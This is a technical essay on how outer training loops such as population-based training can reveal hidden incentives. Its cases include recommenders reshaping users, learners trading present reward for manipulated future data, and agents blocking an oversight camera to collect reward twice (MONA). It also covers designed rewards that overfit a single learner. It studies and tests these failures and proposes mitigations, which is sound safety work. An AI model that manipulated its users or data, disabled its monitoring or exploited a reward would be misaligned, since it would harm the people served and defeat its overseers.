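An outer loop can change what a learner does without any change to its reward. Sometimes that is the aim. Zheng and colleagues (2020) graded their designer on whole lifetimes because a score for single episodes discouraged exploration. In other systems, people count on the learner being short-sighted. A news recommender that learns from one click at a time can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making readers more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. The second way improves accuracy only later, so nothing in the recommender's training encourages it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that adding an outer loop can be enough to encourage such behavior.

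### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data a learner later receives that is caused by the learner's own behaviour. The recommender can change its mix of readers and which articles a given reader clicks on. Such shifts are often welcome. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

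An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, which may still occur by accident.

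A learner can also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak or because training ended too soon. So if a large system doesn't show a behaviour, that is poor evidence that the incentive for it is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on one part of a program.

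### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 at once, whatever the agent did before, but it costs 1 at the next step. A steady defector therefore earns −1/2 per step and a steady cooperator earns 0. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ at every step earns on average

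$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p),$$

so more cooperation is always better in the long run.

The inner learner used an ordinary policy gradient with a discount of zero, so it learned only from the reward of the current step. Such a learner should defect. The test counts cooperation as a failure, because it shows that the training favours giving up reward now for a better situation later. Without an outer loop, the learners almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, the method that replaces the worst of many parallel learners with copies of the best. They used it to tune only the learning rate, and ranked the learners by their reward on the last step before each comparison. With large populations, the learners often cooperated.

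An example with five learners whose behaviour is fixed shows how this can happen. Krueger and colleagues begin the example in their appendix, and the table below completes it. All five learners have been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defection. After every step, PBT replaces the lowest-reward learner with a copy of the highest-reward one.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | What PBT then copies |
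|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 over learner 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 over learner 1 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator over learner 1 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator over learner 2 |

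From step 6 on, everyone cooperates again. Defection spreads only while it is new, and then the defectors' own past catches up with them.

A designer that sets rewards could produce the same result more directly, although Krueger and colleagues did not test one. Suppose it can add a bonus $b$ for cooperating. The short-sighted learner compares a loss of 1/2 with a gain of $b$ and cooperates when $b$ exceeds 1/2. Its average reward on the task rises from −1/2 to 0, so an outer loop graded on that average will favour such a bonus. The inner learner is still as short-sighted as before, but the long-term plan is now built into the designed objective.

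### The same test without actions

The other unit test is a prediction problem, where strategic behaviour would be surprising. The learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both with mean zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, but it drops to zero for one step after the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for $y_2$.

With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for the present step is zero for both. Raising the prediction for $y_2$ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the error at the next step. The manipulation therefore lowers the total expected error over the two steps whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent never leads to it, because every update moves the prediction for $y_2$ back towards zero. When PBT was added, predictions for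 $y_2$ often settled above 0.5 in large populations.

### Why the outer loop has this effect

Krueger and colleagues varied the population from 10 to 1,000 learners and also varied the interval between comparisons. Failures occurred only with a sufficiently large population and a short interval. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, which PBT then copies. With a short interval, PBT copies it more often, and the inner loop has less time to push the copies back towards defection.

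PBT produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, although one would expect longer intervals between comparisons to make the outer loop more far-sighted. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed two mechanisms and looked for an algorithm that had only one of them.

**A longer time-scale.** They replaced PBT with a policy-gradient outer loop that maximized the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ throughout that window. Every act of cooperation costs 1/2, and all but the last one earn 1 within the window, so the total changes with $p$ at a rate of

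$$(T-1) - \tfrac{T}{2} = \tfrac{T}{2} - 1.$$

The rate is −1/2 for one step, zero for two, and 4 for ten. In the experiment, cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if this outer loop works only through the longer window.

**A learner's present policy is correlated with its past policy.** A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better row of the payoff table. Because PBT compares whole learners, a cooperator can look better than a defector on a single step even though cooperating lowered its reward on that step.

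The control for the correlation was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. There was no outer loop, the discount was zero, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. The agent usually repeats its previous action, so it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, for 0, and defection after defection, for −1/2. When the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, earns 1/2 once and −1/2 thereafter, and eventually switches back. If both previous actions were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

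In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07, and the pattern was the same in longer runs of 50,000 steps. In the other runs, it always defected except when choosing at random. Krueger and colleagues got the failures only when they gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and fixed the first state as "cooperated". Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The control shows that the correlation can sustain cooperation, but it is weak evidence that this would often happen without such a setup.

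Theory gives some reason to expect this kind of trouble. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a result by Bell and others on environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy. In such environments, learners that estimate the values of actions cannot settle on a policy that stops looking best once they adopt it, so they may miss the optimal policy. Steady cooperation has this problem, because defecting looks better once a learner cooperates steadily. This fits the failing Q-learners, which kept switching instead of settling.

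An outer loop can also make learners more short-sighted. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022), a meta-gradient tuned the discount $\gamma$ on a task that required a high one. The outer score relied on value estimates made with the inner learner's own discount. This bias pushed $\gamma$ down, and the agent learned the short-sighted policy. When the outer score had its own value estimates, the same method raised $\gamma$ and solved the task. Selection can also favour traits that the score doesn't measure, so the score's definition isn't enough to tell what it will select for. Frans (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, found that evolution under changing conditions produced learners that improved faster, although the score measured only current performance.

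### The simulated recommender

To test for the effect in a richer setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, more often from the more loyal types. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts it first. The user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in that article, and its interest in the article's topic rises slightly. Every recommender therefore causes some shift, so the researchers tested whether PBT makes the shift larger.

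They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without PBT, using the same random seeds. Here PBT only copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps, and didn't tune anything. With PBT, accuracy rose faster and further, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

Better accuracy alone would cause some of that, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, PBT produced less shift than ordinary training, and above that it produced more. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a check early in training could be falsely reassuring. The pattern held only in simulations where the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than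 interests.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which $N$ learners train in $N$ copies of the environment and change places at every step in a fixed rotation. If $N$ is larger than the interval between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

In the dilemma, each learner then inherits the situation that another learner left behind. If the learner before it cooperates with probability $q$, its average reward is

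$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With context swapping, a learner's own cooperation, $p$, only lowers its reward, and the benefit goes to a rival in the same ranking. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level without an outer loop in both unit tests, except in a population of ten with a comparison after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. This is possibly because copying soon fills a small population with near relatives, so a cooperator often follows another cooperator and $q$ rises with $p$ again. Context swapping also prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in all the Q-learning runs.

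Context swapping failed in the recommender. With PBT, it had no significant effect on how fast or how much users changed, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The 20 copies start with the same users but drift apart, so a learner that moves between them has to serve users who need different recommendations.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the recommender experiment with 100 seeds and found a worse outcome. Context swapping at first reduced the drift in preferences by slowing learning, but later it improved accuracy, and the drift ended up larger. They also point out that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because the rotation eventually brings each learner back to every copy.

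Their alternative changes the outer score so that PBT scores each recommender as if it had not affected users' preferences, for example by using the preferences users had at the start. The same paper gives a small example. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. If the score is computed as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1.

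In the recommender, this kind of score reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It could not eliminate the drift, because even random recommendations caused some. The method also requires a simulation or causal model that can adequately estimate what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to decide which influences are unacceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when a system can change what people want. Each one either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting the shifts a recommender would cause before it is deployed, and penalizing the unwanted ones in training. This also requires a model of how users choose.

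### From toy tests to large systems

A failed unit test shows that a training method can reveal an incentive that people believed was hidden, but not how often this will happen elsewhere. The failures under PBT needed short intervals and large populations, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues used far longer intervals and found a few dozen learners enough. Ordinary uses of PBT may therefore be less prone to such failures than the unit tests suggest. This gives little reassurance about a designer that sets rewards, because its bonus keeps acting on the subordinate throughout a long interval.

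PBT failed the unit tests and also increased the shift in the recommender simulation. Context swapping worked in the unit tests but not in the simulation. A small test therefore seems better for finding a problem than for confirming that a fix works.

The feedback loops are real. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that promoted certain content on a short-video platform. Users' responses retrained the recommender, which then reinforced the viewing habits the campaign was meant to weaken. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how users of language models change their prompts, or use a model less, after seeing its answers. In both cases a system's behaviour changes its later data, so an incentive to exploit this may well be present, but neither paper shows that an outer loop has revealed that incentive.

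Short-sightedness can also be a deliberate safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. In one test, the agent should push a single box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If it blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this, but the short-sighted agent did not. An outer loop that tuned the planning horizon to maximize the measured reward would presumably lengthen the horizon until the agent blocked the camera.

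A learned designer could also defeat this protection by supplying the forecasts. The method depends on approval that does not come from observed outcomes, but a designer learns from outcomes. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based the approval on outcomes simulated with a frozen model, their agent learned to exploit that model, and the unwanted behaviour came back.

Language models are harder to test this way. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger discusses running the dilemma on them and notes that it tests learning algorithms, not finished models. If a prompt tells the model its goal, the result may depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating people in its training text. Krueger would find a failure more telling if the model had been fine-tuned on immediate reward inside the test, but a capable model might recognize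 the test, since its training data probably include the paper. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining gives a model no incentive to influence its data because the text doesn't depend on what the model does. That no longer holds when models train on AI-written text, and repeatedly training a model on its own output creates a loop like the recommender's.

### Writing a test for one's own system

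The following procedure combines the methods of these studies.

1. **Trace the influence.** Draw what the subordinate's action affects, and what affects its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use a simple rule for a single decision: there can be an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the action through that thing to the score. Draw this once for a single inner update and once for the outer score. A path that appears only in the second drawing is the one to test.

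2. **Build the smallest environment that contains it.** Give the learner an intended way to do well and an unwanted way that costs a little now and pays more later. Work out the payoffs by hand, so that it is clear which behaviour each loop should favour.

3. **Add versions in which the conflict disappears.** Krueger and colleagues varied the immediate cost of cooperating, including cases where it was zero or negative. If the learner behaves the same way in all versions, the cause may be noise or poor optimization.

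4. **Keep the real outer loop.** Use the system's own scoring rule, selection method and interval, and replace only the task and, if necessary, the subordinate. Run the inner loop alone first. If it already fails, the outer loop is not the culprit.

5. **Check that the learner could have failed.** Reward the unwanted behaviour directly and see whether the learner picks it up. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, shows why this matters. The best agent trained with a learned overseer never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent with a perfect overseer. It had probably not learned enough to do either.

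6. **Vary the interval and the population, and look at individual runs.** An average can conceal a split like the one in Q-learning, where a third of the runs failed. Record the direction of the updates as well as the final behaviour. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) treats these as separate properties of an algorithm, and a short run may reveal only the first.

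7. **Repeat the comparison in the fullest simulation available.** Measure how far the environment has shifted, with and without the outer loop, at equal performance. Include a learner that acts at random, to see how much shift occurs anyway. Any remedy needs to pass here as well, and the runs should continue well after learning has levelled off, because the extra drift from context swapping appeared only late in training.

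## Keeping the objective from fitting a single subordinate

Suppose two policies earn the same total under a designed reward, but one has an outer score of 10 and the other an outer score of 0. The designer looks excellent if its subordinate happens to learn the first policy and useless if it learns the second, although the reward is the same in both cases. An outer loop with a single subordinate measures only one of these results, so a score attributed to the reward may be due to the learner.

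### How ties break

Write $\Pi^*(r)$ for the set of policies that tie for best under a reward $r$. The theory of bilevel optimization has two standard ways to handle such ties. An optimistic solution assumes that the subordinate will pick the tied policy with the highest outer score $J$, and a pessimistic solution assumes that it will pick the one with the lowest:

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_r \max_{\pi \in \Pi^*(r)} J(\pi), \qquad r_{\text{pess}} = \arg\max_r \min_{\pi \in \Pi^*(r)} J(\pi).$$

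Let reward A be the one above, with tied policies worth 10 and 0, and let reward B have a single best policy worth 7. The optimistic solution is A, because 10 is more than 7, and the pessimistic solution is B, because 7 is more than 0. If the subordinate tossed a coin to choose between A's policies, A would average 5, so B would still be better.

Real training runs follow neither assumption. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) show in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that, with the usual algorithms, which of the equally good solutions the subordinate reaches depends on its starting weights and the path its training takes. They also doubt that either solution is worth aiming for. For example, training settings tuned optimistically perform as well as expected only if the inner loop finds the network that does best on the validation data among all those that fit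 the training data equally well, and ordinary training has no way to look for that network.

Ties are common. A neural network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, and a reward leaves a tie whenever it ignores something that affects the outer score. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) reports a search that produced a complete tie in the video game Pong. Each reward paid 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball was behind the left paddle, between the paddles or behind the right one, so there were eight possible rewards. One of the outer scores was the number of points lost by the agent, which played on the right. The search ended with a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good, rather than the obvious reward, which pays when the ball gets past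 the agent's own paddle. Agents trained on the zero reward learned nothing, but an untrained agent loses at Pong anyway, so the high outer score was due to the subordinate's starting point and not to the reward.

### Cold start and warm start

The starting point matters so much because the outer loop can treat it in two ways. Under a cold start, it trains a new subordinate from the original starting weights $w_0$ after every change to the designer. Under a warm start, it keeps the current subordinate and trains it further. If $u_k$ stands for the designer's parameters at outer step $k$, and $\text{Train}(u, w)$ for the weights that result from training on $u$ from weights $w$, the two are

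$$w_{k+1} = \text{Train}(u_{k+1}, w_0) \quad \text{(cold)}, \qquad w_{k+1} = \text{Train}(u_{k+1}, w_k) \quad \text{(warm)}.$$

A full warm start trains the subordinate until it stops improving, but partial warm starts of only a few steps, often fewer than ten, are far more common. PBT uses warm starts, since its members carry their weights from one comparison to the next. The 2018 method of Zheng, Oh and Singh does too. The lifetime method of Zheng and colleagues (2020) is closer to a cold start because every lifetime begins with a random policy.

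A small example shows what a warm start can do. A learner has two weights, both starting at 0, and the real task requires both to be 1. The designer can give the learner only one equation at a time, first $w_1 = 1$ and then $w_2 = 1$. The learner reduces its error on the current equation by gradient descent, which doesn't change the other weight.

| | After the first equation | After the second equation |
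|---|---|---|
| Cold start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Warm start | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The warm-started learner solves the task, but its final objective is just $w_2 = 1$, and a fresh learner trained on that objective ends at (0, 1). The designer produced only poor objectives, one after another, and the warm-started learner's weights retained what it learned from each.

In DoorKey, a designer might first reward picking up the key and later reward only opening the door. An agent trained through both stages could open doors, while a new agent trained only on the final reward might never find the key.

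Vicol and colleagues proved several results for the case where both losses are quadratic, meaning shaped like a bowl or a trough. A trough has a flat floor, so many settings of the weights are equally good, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. A cold start therefore ends at the solution nearest $w_0$ every time, while a warm start moves from its previous solution to the nearest solution for the next objective. If the designer keeps cycling through the same objectives, the warm-started learner approaches weights that satisfy all of them, if any exist.

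If each objective has only one solution, a full warm start and a cold start give the same result, so one could try to remove the ties by adding a small penalty on large weights. In the two-weight example, the penalty would pull $w_1$ back towards 0 during the second stage, but very slowly. With a penalty of strength 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step and is still at 0.37 after 10,000 steps, so the first equation would affect a partial warm start for a long time. For policies, one could instead add a bonus for keeping choices varied, which Kusaka and colleagues used to make the follower's best policy unique. With reward A, such a bonus would lead to an even mix of the two tied policies and an outer score of about 5 from any starting point, given enough training.

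Ties also occur one level up, between designed objectives. In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues' designer set the heights of 13 artificial points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through one real point. Many choices of heights do this perfectly. An exact derivative led to the smallest heights that worked, and truncated derivatives, which largely ignore the shallow directions of the loss, led to larger ones. Such solutions get the same outer score but may behave differently elsewhere. Two rewards in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) did so, although they were indistinguishable on the tasks used to select them.

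### Two points that teach a whole data set

Vicol and colleagues' most striking demonstration uses dataset distillation, in which the designer creates a tiny artificial data set and the subordinate trains only on that. The outer score measures how well the subordinate does on the original data. Since the original data enter only through this score, one would expect the subordinate to learn no more about them than the artificial data contain.

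The original data were two classes of points in the plane, arranged in concentric rings. The designer had two artificial points, one per class, so the designed objective was four numbers at any moment. A small neural network trained on these points with a warm start while the outer loop kept moving them. Over thousands of updates, the points travelled along the circular boundary between the classes. The network fitted their whole path and became almost as accurate on the rings as a network trained on the original data.

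Vicol and colleagues then trained a new network on the final two points, and it did poorly. Training on the pairs of points from earlier in the run didn't work well enough either. The information about the rings was in the weights of the original network, which had been trained on the points as they moved.

The effect also appears with images. The designer produced a single image of 28 by 28 pixels, with a label that could spread its weight over all ten classes. The subordinate was a linear classifier, and the original data were 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Vicol and colleagues also tried ten artificial images, and repeated the test on pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage accuracy on the original data with one artificial image and then with ten.

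| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 / 89.1 | 33.2 / 83.0 | 17.6 / 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 / 97.5 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 50.3 / 59.8 |
| New learner on the warm-start images | 12.9 / 17.1 | 7.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 8.9 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the images from the warm start were nearly useless to a new learner. With one image, a cold start produced a much less accurate classifier, but a new learner did learn something from the image. With ten images, the cold start came within nine percentage points of the warm start on MNIST, and the images still worked for a learner starting from scratch.

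The difference is visible in the labels even without retraining. Under the cold start, the single label soon settled on a mixture of three classes, while under the warm start it kept changing and covered all ten classes over time. If a designer's parameters keep moving long after the outer score has levelled off, the subordinate may be learning from the sequence of parameters, and it is worth training a new subordinate.

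Vicol and colleagues call this a leak of information from the outer objective into the inner parameters. Suppose the outer score uses a validation set. Even if the designer has only a few adjustable numbers, thousands of updates to them can carry a great deal of information about that set into the subordinate. The subordinate's validation score is then no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new data, and can be too high.

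A new learner does not always do worse than the original. Vicol and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Luketina and others that tuned the strength of a weight penalty and of added noise during training. Networks retrained from scratch with the final values did better than the original ones. A weight penalty has a similar effect throughout training, but an image or a reward can teach different things at different times, so more can depend on the sequence of values it takes during training.

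### The same failure with learned rewards

These subordinates were classifiers, but *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a similar failure with agents. The learned reward was a neural network fitted to preferences between pairs of short clips of behaviour. A computer generated these preferences from the true reward. The agent that produced the clips learned from the network's reward while that reward was still changing. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from random starting weights.

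On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied the original agent's training budget, up to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each budget they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each one. With larger budgets, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. Judging the rewards by the original agent's performance would therefore have ranked the budgets in the wrong order.

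They suggest that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward network sees few examples of the steps from bad behaviour to good. A new agent, which starts with bad behaviour, would therefore get little guidance. In a small grid world, a larger budget did not significantly increase the failures, so the effect depends on the setting.

Another grid world had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original agent seldom left that room, so the data included little about the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly gave high rewards there. Some new agents then earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, the errors partly cancelled and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agent's performance hardly changed, so testing that agent alone would not have shown that the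 averaged reward was better.

A reward can also keep working when the learner changes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents with different random seeds came close to the best possible performance on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic.

### Good behaviour can hide a poor reward

A warm start can carry over from one generation to the next. In Capture the Flag, agents copied reward tables and trained policies together, so a table could spread because of skill the policy had learned under an earlier table. A skilled policy may keep playing well under a poor reward for much longer than the 1,000 games between changes.

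Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe an experiment that Ackley and Littman published in 1991, in which simulated creatures wandered over a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each creature had an evaluation network that scored its current situation, with weights fixed from birth. It also had an action network that chose its moves and learned during its lifetime, becoming more likely to repeat moves that led to a higher score. The genes set the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network. Creatures that ate and stayed alive could reproduce, and there was no separate outer score.

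Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before dying out, and those with learning alone came close. Populations with evolution alone died out far sooner. In the early generations of the runs with both, the genes that made the evaluation network rate being near food as good varied little between creatures, while the genes for starting behaviour varied more. Later, the reverse was true, because creatures were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer needed an evaluation network to teach them this.

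This partly supports the idea that good inherited behaviour can hide a bad evaluation function. Once the inherited behaviour was good enough, selection on the evaluation genes weakened, so a creature with poor evaluation genes could survive and pass them on. But more variation in those genes doesn't show that the evaluations had become harmful, and Mitchell and Forrest say the effect had not been completely analysed. A direct test would be to give the late evaluation networks to creatures with random starting behaviour and see whether they still learned to eat.

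### Reward networks in a population of their own

Evolving rewards and policies separately is one way to keep a reward from being credited for the success of a particular policy. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) did this in two five-player games. In Cleanup, players earn a point for every apple they collect, but apples grow only while someone cleans a polluted aquifer, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby, so players who pick everything at once end up with less. In both games, a player can also fine another, which deducts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the other player's.

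Each player learned from its own apples and fines plus a designed reward, which came from a neural network with only two hidden units. The network's inputs were running totals of each of the five players' earnings, with older earnings counting for less. The network could therefore learn to reward a player when others did well, or to penalize a player for getting ahead.

In the simpler design, each of 50 agents had its own reward network, which PBT evolved along with the agent's policy. In the other design, the reward networks formed a separate population, which Wang and colleagues intended to keep them from overfitting to specific policies. For each 1,000-step episode, the program randomly drew five policies and one reward network, which all five players used. PBT then ranked the policies by their individual returns and the reward networks by the group's total return. A network stayed in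 use for a long time before selection could change it, and its fitness was a slow-moving average over many episodes with different policies.

| Design | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| PBT with no designed reward | about 0 | about 400 |
| A network for each agent, random groups | no better | moderately better |
| A network for each agent, cooperators grouped together | very high | very high |
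| One shared network from a separate population, random groups | about as high | about as high |

The numbers are total returns for the group, and a group gets 400 in Harvest when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared networks also matched an earlier hand-designed reward that made players dislike inequality. Unlike the third design, they did not need information about who was cooperative.

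The result does not isolate the effect of protecting against overfitting, because the shared design changed several things at once. Its reward networks were paired with many policies, but they were also selected by the group's return, and all five players had the same reward. In games where selfish players hurt the whole group, selecting for the group's return would probably help by itself. A cleaner comparison would select by the group's return in both arms and change only whether a reward network stays with one policy or moves between policies. Training new policies on the finished networks would then test whether moving them had made the rewards more general.

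One small piece of evidence suggests that random pairing worked as intended. The first layer of the evolved networks processes the players' earnings, and its weights took more or less arbitrary positive values. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random groups, which gave evolution little reason to adapt the weights to particular co-players.

The policies in the pool kept their weights and learned throughout the run, so late in training the pool contained 50 experienced policies and no beginners. A reward that was useless to a beginner could still have scored well. Adding a few untrained policies at regular intervals would help, but their low scores would have to be counted separately to avoid penalizing the reward networks that happened to draw them.

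Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the reward network used the players' predictions of their future earnings instead of their past earnings. It was generally worse and less stable, probably because the predictions are of little use until the players have learned to make them. A designed objective that uses a subordinate's internal estimates depends especially directly on that subordinate, and a new learner will not start with useful estimates.

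### Choosing between two rewards

Suppose an outer loop has produced two rewards. Reward 1 scores 0.90 with the subordinate it was tuned on, but 0.55 and 0.50 with two fresh learners. Reward 2 scores 0.80 with the subordinate it was tuned on, and 0.78 and 0.76 with fresh learners. The selection rule determines which reward is chosen.

| Selection rule | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
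| Score with the tuning partner | 0.90 | 0.80 | Reward 1 |
| Best of the three scores | 0.90 | 0.80 | Reward 1 |
| Average of all three | 0.65 | 0.78 | Reward 2 |
| Average of the fresh learners | 0.525 | 0.77 | Reward 2 |
| Worst of the three scores | 0.50 | 0.76 | Reward 2 |

Taking the best score roughly approximates the optimistic solution, and taking the worst roughly approximates the pessimistic one. The approximations are rough because a few learners of the same kind may all break a tie the same way and never show how bad the alternative is.

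Reward 1 has the higher weighted average only if the tuning partner gets more than 71% of the weight. Even one fresh learner per reward would have been enough to put reward 2 ahead, since averaging it equally with the partner gives at most 0.725 for reward 1 and at least 0.78 for reward 2.

Real results are noisier. If scores vary between fresh learners with a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ learners each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With two learners per reward, the standard error is $s$. The difference of 0.245 in the example would be convincing if $s$ were 0.05, but it could easily be due to chance if $s$ were 0.25.

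The score drops by 0.375 for reward 1 and 0.03 for reward 2 between the tuning partner and the fresh learners. A large drop is a useful warning sign, but picking the reward with the smallest drop is a bad selection rule, because a reward that scores 0.20 with every learner has no drop. Reward 1 is still the better choice for someone who needs only the trained policy, as long as its score of 0.90 holds on data that the outer loop did not use.

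### What restarts cost and what they miss

The main argument for a warm start is that it takes less computation. In the experiments of Vicol and colleagues, a cold start needed between 1,000 and 10,000 inner steps for every outer update, which is why they used linear models and small networks. Over 1,000 outer updates, a cold start with 5,000 inner steps per update takes five million inner steps, whereas a partial warm start with ten per update takes 10,000.

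A compromise is to search with a warm start and periodically check with fresh learners. Testing three fresh learners after every 100 updates, each trained for 5,000 steps, would add 150,000 steps, bringing the total to about 3% of the steps in the full cold start. The check adds so little compute that it is hard to justify leaving it out. But it can only reject bad objectives, and in the experiment with the rings, every pair of points along the way failed with a new network, so there was nothing good to select. If all the candidates fail, the outer loop has to use fresh starts for at least part of the search. The same checks apply when a judge and the policy it scores train together, since earlier training affects both.

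The designer can still overfit when the learner is trained from a cold start. If every restart uses the same $w_0$, the designer can adapt to those weights, so the seed should change between restarts. The designer can also adapt to the length of training, which is usually fixed. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and at each step moves halfway towards a goal set by the designer. The outer score is best when the learner ends at 1, and it trains for one step. The designer will set the goal at 2, so that the learner reaches 1. With a second step the learner reaches 1.5, and with many more it ends near 2, so additional training makes the outer score worse.

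In *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this for linear inner problems with a quadratic outer loss. A designer with enough free parameters can minimize the outer loss for the number of steps used in tuning, and no other number of steps can then do better. Their experiments showed the effect in deep equilibrium networks, which compute each output by repeating a calculation until it settles. The effect was much smaller in meta-learning, where a single set of starting weights has to serve many tasks and cannot fit each one exactly. The repaired reward for glucose monitoring had the same weakness, in that new agents did well on it with the original amount of training but got worse with substantially more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends keeping to the original amount.

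Restarting with the same algorithm also doesn't test whether the reward works for other algorithms. In the food-and-water grid, for example, DDQN learned from a reward table and A2C did not. If the reward is meant for other people's learners, some of the fresh learners should use a different algorithm and a different amount of training. A few more should stay out of the search, because when the outer loop picks whichever of many rewards scores best with a set of fresh learners, that score is biased upwards too.

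## Testing the objective on new tasks, new learners and later training

A reward that trains fresh learners well on the original task may fail on a different task or at a later stage of training. When it does, the low outer score can have at least three causes, and each needs a different fix.

**The designed reward extrapolates badly.** It gives wrong values in situations that did not come up while the outer loop was tuning it. Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a reward network in a grid world called Empty Rooms, where an invisible goal stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new squares until they found the goal. After that, it encouraged them to go straight back to it, because every training world had exactly one goal. In a world with a second, richer goal, an agent that found the poorer one first would presumably keep returning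 to it.

**The reward suits only one stage of learning.** It helps a beginner and misleads an expert, or the reverse.

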